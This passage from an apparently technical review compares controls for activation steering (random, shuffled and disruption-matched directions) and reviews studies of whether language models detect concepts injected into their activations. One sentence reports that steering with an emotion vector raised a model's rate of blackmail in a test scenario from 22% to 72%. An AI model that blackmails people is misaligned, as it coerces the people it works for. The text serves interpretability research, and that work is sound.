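| Random direction | Length | Unrelated compound at the same concentration | The model may be less sensitive to it |
| Shuffled examples | Length, data and method | Inactive control | It may still contain the concept |
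| Equally disruptive direction | Effect on unrelated text | Unrelated compound at an equally toxic dose | Damage outside the text used for matching |
| Reversed vector | Everything but the sign | Compound with the opposite effect on the target | Impurities in the vector reverse too |
| Second vector from other data | The intended concept | Orthogonal probe | Both data sets may share a bias |

To make a random direction, the researcher draws a random number for each dimension and scales the result to the length of the real vector, then adds it at the same layer and tokens. The researcher repeats the test with many random directions, which almost never contain the concept. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built an anti-sycophancy vector for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that random directions typically had an alignment of only about 0.014 with it, positive or negative.

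Raj randomly swapped the answers within pairs, which comes closer to an inactive control. The resulting vector should keep any quirks of the data but lose the concept.

In practice, a vector made by adding the pair differences with random signs can keep much of the concept, and using more pairs doesn't reduce this. Suppose the difference within each pair has a length of 10, of which 6 lies along the real vector. With 100 pairs, the parts along the real vector typically add up to 6 × √100 = 60, while the whole sum has a length of about 10 × √100 = 100, so the alignment is about 0.6 in size. With 10,000 pairs, these lengths become 600 and 1,000, and the alignment is still 0.6. In the Qwen model, Luo and colleagues calculated 0.61 in this way and measured 0.58.

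Matching the disruption takes another step. The usual measure of disruption on unrelated prompts is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push of length c,

disruption ≈ ½ × c² × s

where s is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If the model is four times as sensitive to the real vector as to a random one, the random push must be twice as long to cause the same disruption. The researcher adjusts each length until the disruption matches, and only then measures the behaviour.

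Luo and colleagues did this with 320 directions of each kind and measured how far each shifted the model's preference from the sycophantic answer to the truthful one. The real vector shifted it by 4.23 on average.

| Equally disruptive control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with an alignment of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
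| Random, within the eight main dimensions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Shuffled examples | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The team had required every comparison to be significant at the 1% level, and the comparison with shuffled controls narrowly missed this threshold. Four shuffled controls beat the real vector, and the comparison would have passed if only two had. All four had an alignment of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were nearly the same vector. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the real vector.

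A second requirement was that the vector outperform the controls on the questions where it worked worst, and it failed against all three kinds of control. At least seven of the 128 questions moved in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more, which the average did not show. A vector for continuing English text in French did meet every requirement in both models that Luo and colleagues tried, but neither result held under a stricter sensitivity check.

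### What reversal and a second vector add

If a vector represents a concept, subtracting it should have the opposite effect of adding it. Reversing the sycophancy vector changed the result from 4.23 to −3.90. When Xu subtracted the analogy vector on prompts that invite analogies, the analogy quality score fell from 3.22 to 2.41 out of 5.

If subtracting a steering vector reverses the effect of adding it, that is only limited evidence that the intended concept caused the effect. When steering is weak enough, the effect of almost any direction is proportional to the steering strength, so subtracting a random vector would also reverse its effect. If the vector contains politeness as well as the intended concept, subtracting it reverses both. The test is most useful when it fails, as it did at high strength in the mathematical study.

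A second vector built from other data serves as the equivalent of an orthogonal probe. Gangloff built two types of vector from the same texts about each concept but subtracted a different average for each type, so comparing them is only a partial version of this control. On texts about a special case of a concept, the common type of vector raised the 7-billion-parameter model's reading for the general concept by 0.28 and for the special case by 0.21. The corrected vector changed these readings by 0.05 and −0.07, which suggests that most of the common vector's effect came from the shared mathematical style. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the correction reduced the effect on the general concept only from 0.27 to 0.20.

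Agreement between two vectors is good evidence only if the examples used to build them have different flaws. If the positive examples in both sets are more polite than the negative ones, both vectors will contain politeness and may agree for the wrong reason, as the hairpin RNAs against MELK did.

### Why equal length is not an equal dose

An easy control is to steer with random vectors of the same length, and real vectors often have effects that random ones lack. In Gemma 2 9B, Xu found that random vectors left a combined score for analogy, fluency and following instructions at about 3.22 for every strength up to 2, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94 at a strength of 1. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations instead of adding vectors to them, and rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

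These results rule out the possibility that any vector of that length would produce the behaviour. They don't show whether a vector in another direction to which the model is equally sensitive would produce it. Sensitivity can differ greatly between directions. In Xu's data, the analogy vector made the score collapse at strengths of 1.5 and above, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

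Steering vectors probably have more effect than random vectors of the same length because they come from differences between real activations, so they point in directions that later layers respond to. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of dimensions, many of which hardly matter. When Luo and colleagues adjusted the lengths to equalise disruption, the most effective 5% of random directions had more than half the effect of the real vector. Directions confined to the main dimensions of variation came even closer to the real vector's effect.

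The sycophancy vector outperformed all 320 equally disruptive random directions. Raj's vectors also usually outperformed equally disruptive random directions, though less often than when the random directions were matched only for length. Matching only for length therefore exaggerates how specific steering is, but some specificity remains after correcting for this.

Two directions matched for disruption on one set of prompts may disrupt another set very differently. Luo and colleagues measured disruption over only 16 tokens per prompt, so the match may not hold for longer answers. The formula also assumes a small push, so a match at one strength may not hold at higher strengths.

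### What papers report

Few studies of steering methods cover all three kinds of unexplained effect. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 methods and benchmarks and found that eight included tests of fluency or general performance. Two included at least partial tests of related behaviour, and none included tests of whether that behaviour persisted under unusual or adversarial prompts.

Reports of steering strength can also be ambiguous. Yap describes the tool-use push at a strength of 3 as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If "RMS norm" means the length of the whole activation, the push should have overwhelmed the activation. If it means the typical size of a single number in the activation, the push was only about 0.28 times the activation's length, because an activation with 2,048 numbers is about 45 times as long as its typical number. The second reading seems more plausible because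 the agent still made tool calls in 74% of tasks.

In a 2026 Anthropic paper on emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues used a clearer unit of steering strength. Gangloff reports that they measured strength roughly as a fraction of activation length, and that at 0.05 an emotion vector raised the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 22% to 72%. Adding a vector of that size at right angles to an activation would turn the activation by only 3 degrees, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Gangloff's mathematical vectors had no measurable effect at that strength, but the models and layers differed too much for a direct comparison.

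### Whether the model uses the concept

A vector could pass every control above and still produce the right answer without changing the model's internal record of the concept. To test for this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves, as in a simple game, and write down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of a state without changing the written text.

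If the model uses that record, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, but in only about 2% after comparable changes in random dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so they hadn't merely pushed it towards a fixed answer. This test is closer to target engagement than to an inactive control.

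Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a vector built from its activations on correctly solved examples. The vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, so its effect on behaviour resembled that of a weaker version of the earlier intervention. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the dimensions that held the record. Later layers might still have converted the rest into a change of state, so the result doesn't prove that the vector worked through a different mechanism.

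They found a similar mismatch in ordinary language tasks, where they steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change in activations when the model is given correct examples of the task. Vectors only as long as that typical change had little effect. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other non-random directions of the same length. A correct past tense after steering Qwen is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents the past tense.

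## A disputed case: whether models notice concepts injected into them

Researchers also use steering vectors to test introspection, which here means a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal state. They add a vector for a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Because they know what they added, they can check the answer. But the answer depends heavily on steering strength, and researchers disagree about whether a correct answer shows introspection or only that steering has made the model more likely to say yes.

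### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published online in October 2025) reports this test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and would do so on only some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

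Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept, named the right concept, and made the claim before using the word. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at a strength of 2, about two thirds of the way through the model. A strength of 4 worked roughly as well. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. At lower strengths, Opus 4.1 typically denied that there was an injected thought. At higher strengths, the concept dominated its answers. With the vector for "vegetables", for example, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher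 strengths, it often produced garbled text.

The useful range is also narrow in Google's Gemma 3 27B. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models a blank grey image with the question and measured injection strength relative to the activation's length. At 0.1, Gemma usually missed the injection. At 0.2, it reported 45% of injections, and in 35% of trials it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. At 0.4 and above, its answers could stop following the required format.

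Gemma also described the concept as visible in the blank image more often as the strength increased, from 0% of trials at 0.1 to 23% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. A researcher who tested only 0.4 might conclude that injected concepts cause hallucinations, but the results at 0.2 alone might suggest that the model can often tell a thought from a picture.

### A general push towards yes

To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey added the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The model didn't say yes more often.

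Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of letting it write an answer. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", or log-odds. They counted a detection whenever the injection raised the log-odds, so chance was 50%. They then repeated the injections with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The last two columns of the table give the average change in the log-odds over strengths 1 to 5.

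| Layer | Detection at α = 1 | At α = 3 | At α = 5 | Change, injection question | Change, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | 49.6% | 54.7% | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 50.6% | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 49.7% | −0.41 | −0.40 |

At layer 0, apparent detection rose steeply with strength, but the odds of answering "yes" to the factual questions rose just as much. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference close to zero. In this model, the general push towards "yes" explains the whole effect.

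Hahami, Sinha and Jain reported the same result in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (July 2026) and concluded that yes-or-no questions are unreliable for small models in general. They studied six small models but ran this check only on Llama 3.1 8B. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found a similar shift on both introspective and unrelated questions in Mistral-22B, which gives the conclusion some support from a second model.

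The Llama result doesn't explain Lindsey's well, though. Even with injection at layer 0 and a strength of 5, the probability of "yes" rose only from about 2% to 32%, so Llama would usually still have answered no. Injection made "yes" more likely only at early layers. At layer 20, roughly as deep as Lindsey's best layer, it made "yes" slightly less likely. But Llama may still have the bias at that layer, because Hahami and colleagues injected vectors of the same length at every layer, and the later ones probably had a lower relative strength.

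### How a control question can hide a bias

Lindsey counted yes answers, while Hahami and colleagues measured odds, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose that without an injection a model says yes to the injection question 1% of the time, which would fit Lindsey's zero in 100 trials, and to a factual question 0.01% of the time. An injection that multiplies both odds by 25 raises yes answers to 20% on the injection question and 0.25% on the factual one. Counting yes answers would then seem to show introspection without a general bias toward yes, even though the injection shifted the odds equally on both questions. A fair control question needs starting odds similar to those of the injection question.

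Another of Lindsey's results suggests that Opus 4.1 doesn't have a bias that large. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. A bias that multiplied the odds of a yes by 25 would have raised 20% to 86%. The two prompts differ and there were only 50 trials, so this is suggestive at best. A yes can also mean little, because only 2 of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

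In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) included questions that can reveal a bias more easily. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt gave no further information, and from 0.8% to 39.9% when it included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states.

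Random noise of the same length produced almost no shift, though a control matched only for length can't rule out general disruption. Lindsey had seen the same difference in Opus 4.1, where random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even at that length, the model noticed only 9 in 100.

Probabilities for questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but they started near 0% or 100%, where a change in the odds barely changes the probability. Confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, started with less extreme probabilities. These shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the prompts they shifted more than the probability for the question about injection. Some of the rise to 39.9% may therefore come from injection's effect on any answer the model is unsure of. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested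 only one strength, 20, so their data can't establish whether the injection question and the confusing questions would respond differently at a lower one.

The effect of the prompt also varied between models. The explanatory document that helped the Qwen model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. The Qwen model was most accurate, at 84%, when given meaningless filler text followed by a vaguely worded question.

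*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that injection pushes models towards answering yes to every question. Lederman and Mahowald tested two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted the models' answers and also estimated the odds of "yes" at each layer. Injection mostly left these odds at or below their normal level on unrelated questions, but raised them on the question about injection, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even on trials where the model went on to answer no.

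They also found a narrower bias when they kept the format of the prompt but asked about things the model couldn't have detected. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections at the same layer more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself, so its reports at those layers are not evidence of introspection.

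An earlier version of the paper treated any gap between those last two questions as a sign that the model had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about another model was longer than the prompt about the model itself, and Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection.

### Detecting a disturbance without its content

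When Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They attribute the correct guesses to ordinary steering towards the word for the injected concept.

Two of their other results support this. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but with injections at middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong guesses. With the vector at layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong guesses after about 12.

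Naming the concept is therefore weak evidence about why the model said yes. Macar and colleagues wrote the start of Gemma 3 27B's answer so that it already claimed to detect a thought, and the model then named the right concept 58% of the time. In Lindsey's successful trials, the model could in principle have said yes for a reason other than detecting the concept, and steering could then have supplied the word.

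Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found some evidence against this in the same model. Gemma gave the exact word in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when asked, with the same injection, for the first word that came to mind. Asking about thoughts clearly helped, though the two prompts call for different kinds of answer. None of the other five models in the study showed this advantage where a comparison was possible. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, reported 61% of injections but named only 3% of the concepts.

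Even if models really can detect a disturbance, they may be responding to anything odd rather than to injections specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed the ordinary test, but they often called this an injection too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither these models nor Gemma 3 27B could reliably tell an altered prompt from an injection. They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude, which is not accessible outside Anthropic.

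Some tests don't use yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify the sentence. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Making the model more likely to say yes can't raise this score. The method worked only when they injected the concept at early layers. At layer 2, a strength of 5 worked best among those they tried.

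Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much such a success means. They ran a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, with a push at layer 0 four times as long as a typical activation. The model was right 90% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on its activations was right 99% of the time. Even in an untrained network, a classifier found the altered sentence in 37% of trials, where chance is 11%. A push that strong leaves an easily detected trace, so a model that finds it may still be unable to report anything else about its own processing.

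### Which answers count

At high strengths, the reported detection rate depends on how researchers count incoherent answers. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are incoherent and 10 of the other 20 claim to detect a thought. The detection rate is 10% if researchers count the incoherent answers as failures and 50% if they exclude them.

Lindsey counts garbled answers as failures, as do Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, which is one reason their success rates fall when the steering strength goes above its best value. Lederman and Mahowald exclude these answers because they aren't evidence for or against introspection. That is reasonable, but their rates therefore describe only the trials in which the model still made sense, much as a biologist might record a phenotype only in the cells that survived a toxic dose.

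The paper's criteria allowed strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent at the worst layer. They also required detection to reach at least 25% at the best layer, which for Llama 3.1 405B meant keeping strengths 7 to 10 and dropping 3 to 6. Choosing strengths by how much detection they produce makes the average detection rate higher than it would be over the full range. The paper reports coherence and the results for weaker strengths separately, so readers can see the difference.

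Garbled answers can also make a control look better than it is. At high strengths, Opus 4.1 answered Lindsey's unrelated questions with text that was neither yes nor no, which keeps the share of yes answers low even when there is a strong bias toward yes. Lindsey saw no such breakdown at a strength of 2, so the main comparison is sound.

A weakness of studies that compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is that they always get a result, even at a steering strength where the model would have written nonsense if allowed to continue.

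### The mechanism in Gemma

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce reports of injected concepts. They tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and got the best results at 4. Normally, a set of features they call gates pushes the model towards answering no when asked whether it notices an injected concept. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

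The researchers also tested whether the vectors simply push along a single direction that means "yes". If so, a vector and its exact opposite could never both cause detection. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference once as it was and once reversed. In 23% of pairs, both versions caused detection. Features that directly promoted "yes" also had no measurable effect.

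This rules out the simplest form of the yes explanation for Gemma, but injection could still suppress a general habit of saying no, since many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general. If so, the model should also become more likely to say yes to other questions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma 100 factual questions whose correct answer was no, and injection at the same layer never changed its answer. That suggests the gates are more specific, though counting answers could again miss a smaller change in the odds.

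Gemma seems to acquire the ability to notice injected concepts late in training. Before the stage that turns it into a chat assistant, it answered that it detected a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of the tests needed to settle the dispute exist, but in different studies and on different models. A decisive experiment would combine them on one model, over a range of injection strengths, and report both the odds of "yes" and every written answer, including garbled ones. It would also ask a reversed question, such as "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?", which a model that detects an injection should answer with "no".

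| Explanation | Unrelated questions with the same starting odds | Reversed question | Prompt that pushes the concept, with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General push towards yes | Shift as much as the injection question | More "yes" | No clear prediction |
| Sensitivity to anything unusual | Shift little | More "no" | Model often reports an injection |
| Detection of altered activations | Shift little | More "no" | Model rarely reports an injection |

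Adding equally disruptive random directions would show whether the model responds to the concept or only to the disturbance.

Different explanations may also be correct at different strengths. Answers to the injection question might shift more than answers to the matched questions at a strength of 2, but not at a strength of 8. A study that tested only one of those strengths would then be misleading. Outside researchers can run all of these tests on open models, but only Anthropic can run them on the Claude models behind the original claim.
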